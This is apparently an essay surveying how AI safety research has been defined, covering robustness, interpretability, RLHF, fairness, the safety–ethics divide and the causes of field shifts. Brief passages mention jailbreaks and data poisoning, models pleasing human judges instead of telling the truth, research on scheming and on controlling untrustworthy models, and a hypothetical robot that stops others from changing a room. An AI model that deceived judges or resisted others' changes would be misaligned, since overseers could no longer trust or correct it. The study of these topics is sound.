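The tracker's totals mostly reflect recent work, since 91 percent of its safety papers date from 2024 to 2026. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on monitoring, scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost nothing. The early ranking rests on only 105 papers across 17 topics, so robustness may have led with a few dozen papers.

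Silva and Oduro find a different order for 2020. In their data, work on understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Over the same period, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent, and agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. The 2020 shares are based on just 34 papers, about 19 of them on understanding models. The number of papers on understanding models still grew about twentyfold, to roughly 417 in 2025.

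Differences in method probably explain the conflict over 2020. Silva and Oduro included three language-processing conferences, where interpretability was already popular, and classed attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research. The two studies agree much better if adversarial robustness and red teaming count as one topic, which then makes up 25 percent of the papers in each (584 in the tracker and 549 in Silva and Oduro's data). In the tracker, interpretability has 359 more papers than adversarial robustness alone, but only 73 more than the combined topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly put jailbreaking under adversarial attacks.

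Research on catastrophic risks is rare in both studies. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for 101 of the papers in the tracker (4 percent) and 28 of those in Silva and Oduro's study (1 percent), though neither covers the preprints and reports where much of this work appears.

### Adversarial robustness

Security researchers were fooling machine-learning systems a decade before deep learning made the subject famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004 and to research on spam filters. A simple filter adds up a score for each word in an email. Suppose "prize" scores 3, "meeting" and "regards" score −1 each, and the filter blocks any email that totals more than 2. Adding "meeting" and "regards" to a spam email that scores 3 lowers its total to 1, so it gets through.

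The field's early meetings were about computer security. They included a NIPS workshop in 2007 and the AISec series, which reached its tenth edition in 2017. Interest surged in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep network. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers treat 2014 as the field's start and rediscover known results. The robustness clusters that Toner and Acharya found contain almost no papers from before 2014, which suggests that newer work had weak citation links to older work.

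Robustness entered AI safety in stages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) included robustness to changed conditions, such as when an office-cleaning robot works on a factory floor, but left deliberate attacks to the security field. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its co-authors, was already inviting work on both to his 2016 workshops under the label of reliability. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) then put both under robustness, the first of its four areas of safety. Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both papers. Nicholas Carlini had published attacks on neural networks at a leading security conference in 2017, so by 2021 at least one prominent researcher of such attacks was writing under the safety label.

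Some safety researchers doubted that such work belonged in AI safety. A curator of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" for inclusion. The curator thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

Many security researchers continued to call their work "security" rather than "safety". *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety and security researchers as two communities that had developed somewhat separately. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. In one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models, Qi and colleagues found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times,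 and none of the five uses was in a discussion of attacks on the model.

Jailbreaks brought both communities to the same systems, but with different standards of success:

safety: minimise the average loss over expected inputs

security: minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions. It would fail about ten times over ten million ordinary prompts, which might be acceptable if the standard is reliability in ordinary use. But an attacker who finds the right prompt can make it fail every time, so the defence is worthless if the standard is resistance to attack.

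The same difference lies behind a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics point out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making advice is usually too crude to use. Qi and colleagues answer that, from a security perspective, the guardrail itself should be protected, and breaking it is a failure even if nobody gets hurt. This seems a good reason to study jailbreaks while the consequences are still modest.

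Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose dividing the subject by intent, so that safety covers unintended harm and security covers deliberate attacks. They compare the two to methods for protecting a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker who alters the message can calculate a new one. Stopping the attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key.

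Under this scheme, adversarial robustness, jailbreaks and data poisoning belong to security, while learning from human feedback, interpretability, bias and robustness to natural changes in conditions belong to safety. For robustness, this restores the boundary that Amodei and colleagues drew in 2016, but interpretability and fairness now count as safety.

Intent can be hard to determine because, as Qi and colleagues note, ordinary users sometimes type hostile prompts out of curiosity or for fun. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem, so their proposal does not describe agreed usage.

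Meanwhile, researchers who study adversarial attacks have changed what they study and some of the terms they use. *Position* (2025) reports a shift from simple models with well-defined goals to large language models, for which success is harder to define and measure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses "adversarial alignment" to mean a model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone manipulates its input. Part of this older community has thus adopted the language of alignment, while Lin and colleagues argue that work on adversarial attacks should move back to security.

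Some official names have also changed to emphasize security. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to the LessWrong post *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Interpretability

Amodei and colleagues' list of related problems included the question "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" People ask this for different reasons, and Qi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of understanding. They use "explainability" for accounting for a system's decisions, such as why it rejected a loan applicant, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible for them. They use "interpretability" for understanding the system's inner workings, which can help engineers find hidden behaviour and faults before they cause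 harm.

Silva and Oduro classify interpretability research by its purpose. They count research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it studies a toy model. They count explanations for the people a decision affects as ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow models as reliability research. They found 761 safety papers on interpretability but only 31 ethics papers mainly about explanations for affected people.

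They also reclassified 344 papers from Roytburg and Miller's explainability category. Of these, 44.5 percent went to reliability, 19.2 percent to safety, 18.3 percent to ethics and 18.0 percent to general machine learning. Most explainability research therefore falls outside a narrow definition of safety.

The part of interpretability research that joined AI safety is mostly called "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, who first used it publicly in 2020. The dominant method for image models then was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Olah wanted to distinguish this method from using a network's internal numbers to work out what its parts compute.

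Researchers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic extended the approach to language models in 2021. One of their best-known findings explains how a model given the sequence A B A B A can predict that B comes next. Some components locate an earlier A, and others attend to whatever followed it. The researchers called these components together induction heads.

Language-processing researchers had been studying the insides of such models since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference, ACL, introduced an interpretability track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented the older group's methods and repeated its debates, such as whether a correlation inside a network shows what causes its output. Both had published in the older tradition, so this is one side's account, though the dates support it.

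"Mechanistic?" (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of "mechanistic", ranging from a strict claim about causes inside the network to any interpretability research at all. One meaning refers only to the community a paper comes from, so it separates groups of researchers more than research problems. Under that meaning, the same experiment may count as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through alignment, and as ordinary interpretability if they came from natural language processing.

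The older community has only partly adopted the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language-processing researchers as embracing it, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics had not widely adopted it. It gives the example of probing, which tests what information a network's internal activity contains and is older than the label, though researchers now often class it as mechanistic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still links mechanistic interpretability closely to Anthropic and the safety community, but finds that academic labs increasingly work on it. It also describes a recent split between an ambitious camp that wants a full scientific theory and a pragmatic one that wants useful fixes for particular cases.

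*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 34 arXiv preprints in 2020, 125 in 2023 and 657 in 2025, from a search for mechanistic interpretability, probing and sparse autoencoders (a tool for separating the concepts mixed together inside a network). The search left out plain "interpretability" because that term had matched almost all of general machine learning. Since the search includes probing, some of the growth may come from the older community.

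### Learning from human feedback

Robotics researchers were teaching machines from demonstrations and corrections long before chatbots existed, and there is no sign in Toner and Acharya's reward-learning clusters that these researchers adopted the safety label.

Amodei and colleagues treated the subject as a problem of limited supervision. Their imaginary cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. People would soon tire of being asked about each item, so the robot has to learn from a small number of answers.

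In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for doing this. People look at two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each example a score *r* that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 percent. If the scores are equal, it is 50 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The original system then learns behaviour that earns high scores, so a limited number of human judgements can guide much more training.

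Applied to language models, this became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant that refuses some requests. Qi and colleagues describe it as part of the alignment work that the safety community championed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts preprints that mention RLHF, reward models or newer ways of training on preferences and, separately, all AI safety preprints.

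| Year | Preprints on RLHF and related methods | AI safety preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

Between 2021 and 2025, the RLHF count grew 71-fold and the safety count 11-fold. The RLHF figure probably overstates the growth of the research, because the search terms include methods that had no name in 2021 and may miss earlier work on the same problem.

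According to the post, RLHF "won", stopped being a safety topic and became part of mainstream machine learning. The conference data support only part of this. Alignment training is still the second-largest safety topic in the tracker and the third-largest in Silva and Oduro's data, so the subject hasn't left the field. However, neither study counts every use of the technique as safety. A paper on training a model with preferences to refuse dangerous requests would probably count as safety, while one on using the same algorithm to improve math answers would probably count as general capabilities.

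By the database curator's stricter test, routine RLHF is no longer safety research. In 2017, learning from human preferences was a speculative research project by people worried about advanced AI, but companies would now do it even if nobody had such worries, because customers want assistants that follow instructions. Research on RLHF's failures, such as models learning to please the people judging them instead of telling them the truth, could still count as safety research.

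The tracker's compilers have published the data needed to measure this shift. An analyst could find all the accepted papers on preference training and calculate what share the tracker classes as safety each year. A falling share would show the technique spreading beyond safety even as the number of safety papers about it grew.

### Fairness

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues left fairness out of their account of AI safety, but they cited six works on discrimination, so it was already an active subject. Fairness gained a dedicated conference, FAT*, in 2018. Since then, whether it counts as part of AI safety has depended almost entirely on who was defining safety.

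Sources disagree about whether fairness is part of AI safety. The SafeML workshop and ETO both included it. Qi and colleagues put it under alignment, because a model should treat minority groups with respect, though they also describe fairness researchers as a distinct community. Lin and colleagues call a biased medical system "unsafe" even if it is secure against data theft. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not make fairness one of their four areas, and the tracker puts it in a separate class.

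Silva and Oduro also keep fairness separate from safety, but they do so to study the consequences of that separation. Their *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro argue that the dominant definition of AI safety similarly treats some people's injuries as catastrophe and other people's as bias. They take that definition from AI companies' safety frameworks, most of which have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

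They drew three expectations from the argument and stated in advance what would contradict each one. They expected research on racial harm to stay out of the venues that publish safety papers, and safety papers to rely more on tests of models than on evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. They also expected authors to describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure caused it.

A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and selected 8,374 that might concern ethics or safety. A related model then examined these more closely and classified 4,226 as ethics papers and 2,182 as safety papers. It also recorded each paper's methods and whether its abstract mentioned race or harm to people.

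| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Safety's share grew 13-fold and overtook that of ethics, which stayed between about 5 and 7 percent. The sharpest rise was from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2024. The tracker shows almost the same jump, but the studies are not fully independent because they share three conferences and used models from the same family.

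Research on racial harm grew about as fast as ethics research but more slowly than safety research. Race-focused papers made up 5 to 7 percent of ethics research every year. There was one for every two safety papers in 2020 and one for every 19 in 2025. Over the whole period, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO (a smaller conference on equity and access) published 55 percent of the 254 race-focused papers but 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study.

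Safety papers also used automated metrics more often than ethics papers did (94 percent versus 69 percent) and studies of people less often (about 1 percent versus 10 percent). Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. This gap would look narrower under a more ordinary meaning of "harm to people", because the instructions did not count catastrophic risk alone as such a harm. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore fall outside the 11 percent.

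Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this separation is partly a result of their rules, which classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They describe three of their measures as independent of those rules, but one of the three, how often safety papers mention race, depends on them because they determine which papers count as safety.

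The publication venues and the authors' wording are better evidence. The model coded wording separately from class, and it coded 245 of the 254 race-focused abstracts as describing the harm in the language of ethics. It coded only three as using the language of safety, either alone or with the language of ethics. A second language model coded the wording the same way for 96 percent of the papers that both models classed as race-focused. Fairness researchers who study race have therefore mostly not adopted the safety label, even though ETO's definition would count much of their work as AI safety.

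Some of these papers study harm caused by safety measures. Developers use filters and extra training to stop language models from producing toxic text, and several papers found that these methods harm speakers of African American English. When a filter misclassifies a dialect as abuse, the harm is unintended, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues meant by an accident. The researchers who documented such effects presented and published this work as ethics.

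## What drove the merges and splits

Research on toxicity filters shows that a paper's subject does not determine which field it belongs to, so something other than subject must have caused the merges and splits. Researchers and commentators have offered several explanations, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Technical change | Groups overlap soon after they begin to study the same systems |
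| Deliberate field-building | Growth follows new organisations, training and prizes, and recruits share a vocabulary and co-authors |
| Boundary work (arguments over who belongs) | The label moves back and forth depending on who defines it, while the research changes little |
| Companies and governments | Topics and names change after corporate or official decisions |

Money is an alternative to all of these explanations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests among the causes of the split between safety and ethics, but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main drivers of open confrontation between the fields, though they did not study these factors.

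### Language models as a shared subject

In 2018, a fairness researcher might have studied a credit-scoring model, while a robustness researcher studied an image classifier and a safety researcher studied a simulated robot. By 2023, all three could be studying the same chatbot. If studying the same system caused the fields to overlap, the overlap should appear in papers written after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022.

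Safety's share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.2 percent in 2024, according to the conference tracker on LessWrong. Authors could have been reacting only to events before the submission deadlines.

| Conference | Papers due | Latest major event by then |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | ChatGPT not yet released |
| ICML 2023 | January 2023 | Release of ChatGPT |
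| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | Release of GPT-4 in March |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | Public statement on extinction risk in May |
| ICML 2024 | February 2024 | Bletchley Park summit in November |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | Bletchley Park summit, six months earlier |

Researchers had less than six months to respond to ChatGPT in the 2023 papers, and no time in those at ICLR. They had between ten and eighteen months for the 2024 papers. The timing therefore fits well with technical change as an explanation, but by September 2023 researchers had also lived through months of public argument about extinction.

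Preprints provide a second check because they appear without waiting for review. Preprints on training models with human preferences, the technique behind ChatGPT, increased more than sixfold in 2023 and almost fourfold in 2024. Preprints on AI safety as a whole doubled in 2023, then grew about two and a half times in 2024. The technique thus spread first, and the rest of safety research sped up a year later.

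The conference figures could have risen even if researchers' interest in safety had not changed. Suppose that 10 percent of papers on language models concern safety, compared with 0.5 percent of all other papers. If language models are the subject of 10 percent of a conference's papers, safety's share is:

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.45%

If they become the subject of 40 percent, it is:

0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 0.5% = 4.3%

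These invented figures reproduce almost the whole jump. An analyst could replace them with real ones by using the tracker's published data to calculate what share of language-model papers concerned safety each year. A constant share would mean that safety research had grown in step with language-model research, while a rising share would point to another cause as well.

Two findings count against a purely technical explanation. Language models gave both ethics and safety researchers a new subject, yet in Silva and Oduro's data the share of ethics papers changed little while the share of safety papers rose sharply. Perhaps ethics researchers switched from older systems to chatbots but their numbers grew little faster than the conferences did, while safety gained newcomers. A shared subject should also have made the wording of both fields' abstracts shift closer together, but most of the shift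 was in safety abstracts.

The explanation better accounts for which topics overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that work on jailbreaking and data poisoning now appears at the ethics conferences. Noisy data and outliers are an older problem that has little to do with chatbots. They are the subject of about 12 percent of the papers that address only one field's concerns, but of only one of the 131 papers that combine both.

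### Building a field on purpose

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people who set out to make AI safety a field and describe a merger of communities. In their account, a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, has formed since the early 2000s. It brought together people drawn to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that people alive in the distant future matter greatly to what we should do now).

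One study examined four activities that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It illustrates how they connect with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. In this account, each activity leads to the next, and people who follow this route end up in companies, universities and policy organisations while still reading and trusting the same people.

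In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a contest with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and entrants learned that they would probably never be paid. An update to the announcement encouraged them to save their work for a similar contest that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023. The community survived the loss of this funder, as Ahmed and colleagues point out. But FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, so nobody can say how the field would have fared without the surge of interest that followed.

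Field-building explains the separation between safety and ethics better than technical change does. People who find jobs, reading and collaborators through the same forums tend to write papers together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the ethnography to describe close networks, common jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone comes to share the same assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

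The ethnography cannot show how much of this is unique to safety, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in any depth. That community may also have close networks and a private vocabulary. A description of how people join a field also cannot show how many would have joined anyway.

Dates help a little in separating the effects of organisers and funding from those of language models. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop with prizes for work on existential risk called for submissions before ChatGPT existed, so organisers and prize money had already brought that subject to a leading conference. Safety preprints grew by only about a fifth between 2021 and 2022, but training takes time. Someone who took a course in 2021 might publish a first conference paper in 2024, during the surge that language models would also explain.

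### Turning arguments about risk into engineering problems

A community outside academia could enter machine learning only with problems that machine learning researchers recognised as their own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) observed that AI safety still had no conference of its own, although larger conferences by then regularly held workshops on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supplied many of the problems those workshops needed.

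Dario Amodei explained its origins in an interview with Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Amodei had found useful papers on how machine-learning systems go wrong, but they were scattered across largely separate subjects. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found them thought-provoking, but he believed that machine-learning researchers should, for now, keep to systems like existing ones. He wanted to work in the space between these two bodies of writing.

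The paper's treatment of side effects shows how the translation worked. Bostrom's readers worried that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would sweep aside everything the goal left out. Amodei and colleagues replaced the superintelligence with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. Nothing in the reward mentions the vase in its path, so the robot has no reason to go round it. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for disturbing the room:

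reward = reward for moving the box − penalty × distance between the room's present state and its starting state

If a robot is penalized for any difference from the room's starting state, it would try to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better penalty measures the distance from the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. Once the problem is framed this way, a doctoral student could simulate it and publish the results, and nobody has to believe in superintelligence to work on it.

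*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distanced itself somewhat from earlier writers. It described the "futurist community" as more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning, and warned that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

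Fairness problems helped motivate the paper. In the interview, Amodei recalled speech recognisers that failed on accented English and a Google photo system that labelled people of colour as gorillas. Both cases had helped convince him that such systems fail unpredictably. An ethics researcher would cite the same cases as examples of discrimination. The paper supported work on fairness but treated accidents as a different class of problem. That choice, more than any difference in the underlying failures, kept research on fairness and research on accidents separate.

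The translation had a price for people whose main concern was extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They offered four possible reasons:

- Survival concerns so many people, now and in future, that no single researcher can easily pursue it as a goal.
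- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most relevant work also helps with smaller problems, and authors find those easier to explain.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational news coverage put some academics off.

They meant a lack of sustained, open discussion of how AI could end humanity and which technical work might prevent it, and they tried to provide that discussion for 29 research directions. They were not claiming a lack of interest in powerful machines, since one agenda they reviewed was called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

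Their third reason comes close to describing *Concrete Problems* itself, and they saw this overlap with present-day problems as an advantage because it could lead to collaboration. They also noted that people often exclude fairness, accountability and transparency from safety because such problems seldom threaten life or property directly. They argued that these problems could also become matters of survival as AI systems gain influence over whole societies, much as badly governed human institutions endanger the public today.

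Robustness and alignment research began sharing workshops in 2016, before ChatGPT, so language models cannot be the reason. The translation took longer to change what researchers cited. CSET's citation map, for example, places the paper beside Bostrom and Kurzweil.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the ways scientists describe their own and others' work as inside or outside science, often to win authority, shut out rivals or protect their independence. Amodei and colleagues did this when they contrasted their experiments with futurism, and FAccT's organisers did it when they declined papers on "purely hypothetical concerns". Both groups defended the boundary they drew as a matter of good method.

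The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns extinction. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He quoted a 2016 newspaper article by Kate Crawford of Microsoft as an example of the presentist case. Crawford wrote that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence distracted from real problems. She argued that machine-learning algorithms were already absorbing sexism and racism and might be worsening inequality at work and in the courts.

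According to this argument, existing systems already injure people, whereas extinction is speculative. Public attention and research effort are limited, so devoting them to extinction leaves less for people who need help now.

A later version of the argument is about power. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest dangers of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. On this view, talk of runaway machines does harm as well as wasting time, because it draws attention away from the companies that build them.

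One reply disputes how harms are weighed, arguing that if everyone's life has equal value and future people count, even a small chance of losing all of them is a grave matter. Baum found it ironic that the same belief in equality leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to treat it as minor compared with extinction. Critics can accept the principle and still deny that anyone knows enough about future AI to act on it. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could.

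Another reply is that the two concerns don't compete. At the White House's 2016 events on AI, Conn saw speakers insist on discussing only short-term issues, then describe research on control, transparency and bias, which she thought also mattered in the long term. A third is that extinction does attract attention, but that this is useful because fear focuses thought and funding. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* accepts that focus has value but argues that it backfires if it crowds out other research or weakens public trust.

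Ethics papers were not crowded out at conferences. In Silva and Oduro's data, their number nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers rose slightly. These counts don't cover newspapers, ministers' schedules or company budgets, where the critics expected much of the damage.

The dispute predates modern language models, but they intensified it. *Measuring the Machine* describes the research community in 2023 as "highly fractured". That December, SoLaR's organisers put safety and fairness in one workshop. Official topic lists were bringing the two subjects together even as the public quarrel divided researchers, perhaps because the people arguing hardest were not the ones writing the calls for papers.

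### Attempts to abandon the division

Some researchers thought the field shouldn't be divided into near-term and long-term concerns. Baum proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about the policies and collaborations formed now, because these could shape what happens later. They also argued that people working on privacy or bias could benefit from long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

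*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* objects that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently, and that the terms poorly capture real differences in priorities. *Bridging the gap* looks for ways to cooperate without agreeing on fundamentals. It borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from law, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about loss of control could both back compulsory audits.

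In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe kept the safety label but challenged what it covered. They compared three of the five problems with actual failures. They posted the paper in January 2024, but its newest references date from 2020, so the argument appears to predate ChatGPT.

An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian away from a crossing, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to check on its operators, but American crash investigators found that managers rarely used it, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A safety researcher might instead treat the crash as a problem of absent supervision and design a system that copes without a supervisor.

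In another case, a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years trying to turn IBM's Watson into an adviser for oncologists. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. It then failed to adjust when a new drug, approved on results from only 55 patients, changed the treatment of lung cancer. Amodei and colleagues' idea of scalable oversight describes the shortage of good feedback, but it offers no way to decide whether a hospital should use machine learning to advise oncologists at all.

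Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research needed a "socio-technical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and organisations around it. Their three hand-picked cases show that a purely technical diagnosis can miss the cause that investigators consider most important, but not how often social or organisational causes matter. The 2016 paper did not claim to cover such causes.

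Language models gave this position a larger audience. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson wrote that the spread of these models had led many people to look to AI safety for answers that its technical agenda could not supply. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, had co-written the May essay on extinction, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House's science office. In November 2023, Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford University between safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting.

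These efforts probably contributed to the broader calls for papers that followed, including FAccT's for 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the efforts may also explain why safety papers more often list ethical concerns beside their own without examining them closely. But the definition of AI safety remains unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition would include all fairness research with that aim. They find that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

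### What companies and governments want safety to mean

Companies have reasons to publish on some topics and avoid others. Work on human feedback makes a product more useful as well as safer. Training a model to deceive people, in order to study deception, doesn't improve the product and might alarm regulators. Delaney and Guest considered these incentives in their survey of three AI companies, and found no papers on controlling untrustworthy models.

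Incentives could explain that pattern, but so could other causes. Control is also rare in the conference tracker, where most authors presumably don't work for those three companies. Researchers had barely begun to use the term by mid-2024, when Delaney and Guest's survey ended. Incentives are a more convincing explanation for why human feedback became routine, because companies had a product to sell.

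Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), make the stronger claim that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists restrict what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. The growing number of ethics papers at large conferences suggests that any such limit is not a ban on the subject. It might still affect which kinds of ethics research get published, given how much of the ethics research at NeurIPS and ICML concerns privacy.

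Governments took up the safety label in late 2023, when President Biden issued an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute within a few days of each other. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* reported that month on a suggestion from Ahmed and colleagues' research that "AI safety" might name a community rather than a concept. If so, a government that adopts the name also gives that community more say over which harms matter.

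The agenda of the Bletchley Park summit partly supports this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite an appeal, published by the British computing society BCS, in which technology professionals asked the prime minister to make ethics a priority at the summit. In their joint declaration, the governments mentioned fairness, accountability and privacy, but they singled out the "frontier" of AI as the source of particular safety risks, such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks.

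The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as catastrophic risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the first four subjects from the second edition and covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier, because these risks are uncertain and because they wanted the report to complement a new United Nations panel with a wider remit. Fairness thus left an official definition of AI safety because of a division of labour between the report and the panel, while conferences were bringing fairness and safety research closer together.

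Critics contributed to the second edition, so a shortage of them does not explain its narrower scope. Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the 2023 essay on extinction, was a senior adviser, and Dobbe reviewed a draft informally. The wider scope had not satisfied everyone either, since adding a subject to a list does not change the methods researchers apply to it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the earlier edition, which still covered bias.

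When the British government dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name in 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on freedom of speech. When the American government did the same that June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. Both governments had changed leaders since 2023, and no research finding prompted either renaming.

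Researchers did not abandon the subject in response. Safety's share of conference papers in the tracker rose again in 2025 and 2026. But the tracker classifies papers by content, so it would not show if authors had started to write "security" where they once wrote "safety".

### Matching causes to shifts

No single explanation covers all the shifts, and their dates rule out some combinations.

| Shift | When | Best-fitting explanation | Rival that timing cannot exclude |
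|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness joins safety agendas | 2016–2021 | Field-building, since a few of the same people wrote the agendas and ran the workshops | The surge of interest in fooling deep networks after 2014 |
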